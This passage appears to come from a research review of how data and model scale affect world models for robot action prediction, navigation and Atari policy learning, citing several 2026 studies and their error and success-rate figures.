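*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) increased the amount of pretraining data for a WAM while keeping its architecture, batch size and 32,000 training steps fixed. The error in predicted actions on held-out data fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data ($R^2 = 0.949$). Because the number of steps was fixed, longer training cannot explain the improvement.

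The gains from more data can be small. *OpenNWM* (2026), a study of robot navigation, quadrupled the amount of unlabelled video while keeping everything else fixed, which reduced a measure of visual prediction error by 6.08%. *μ0* (2026), whose model predicts movement in three dimensions, varied data and model size separately. Twenty times more data reduced its error by about 5% to 6%, while a model 7.6 times larger reduced it by 7% to 11%.

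In one test, adding the μ0 model's features raised a small action network's success rate from 10.6% to 25.6%. With an action network twice the size, they raised it only from 28.3% to 30.3%. A better world model may matter less when the action network is larger.

The most direct evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Atari. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trained models of different sizes on fixed recordings and then trained policies entirely inside them. When each model learned a single game, larger models helped in some games and hurt in others. When one model learned all 26 games, performance improved with size in every game once the model was large enough to fit its training data. Larger models therefore helped more reliably when the data were more varied, but the policies were tested only on the games in the recordings.
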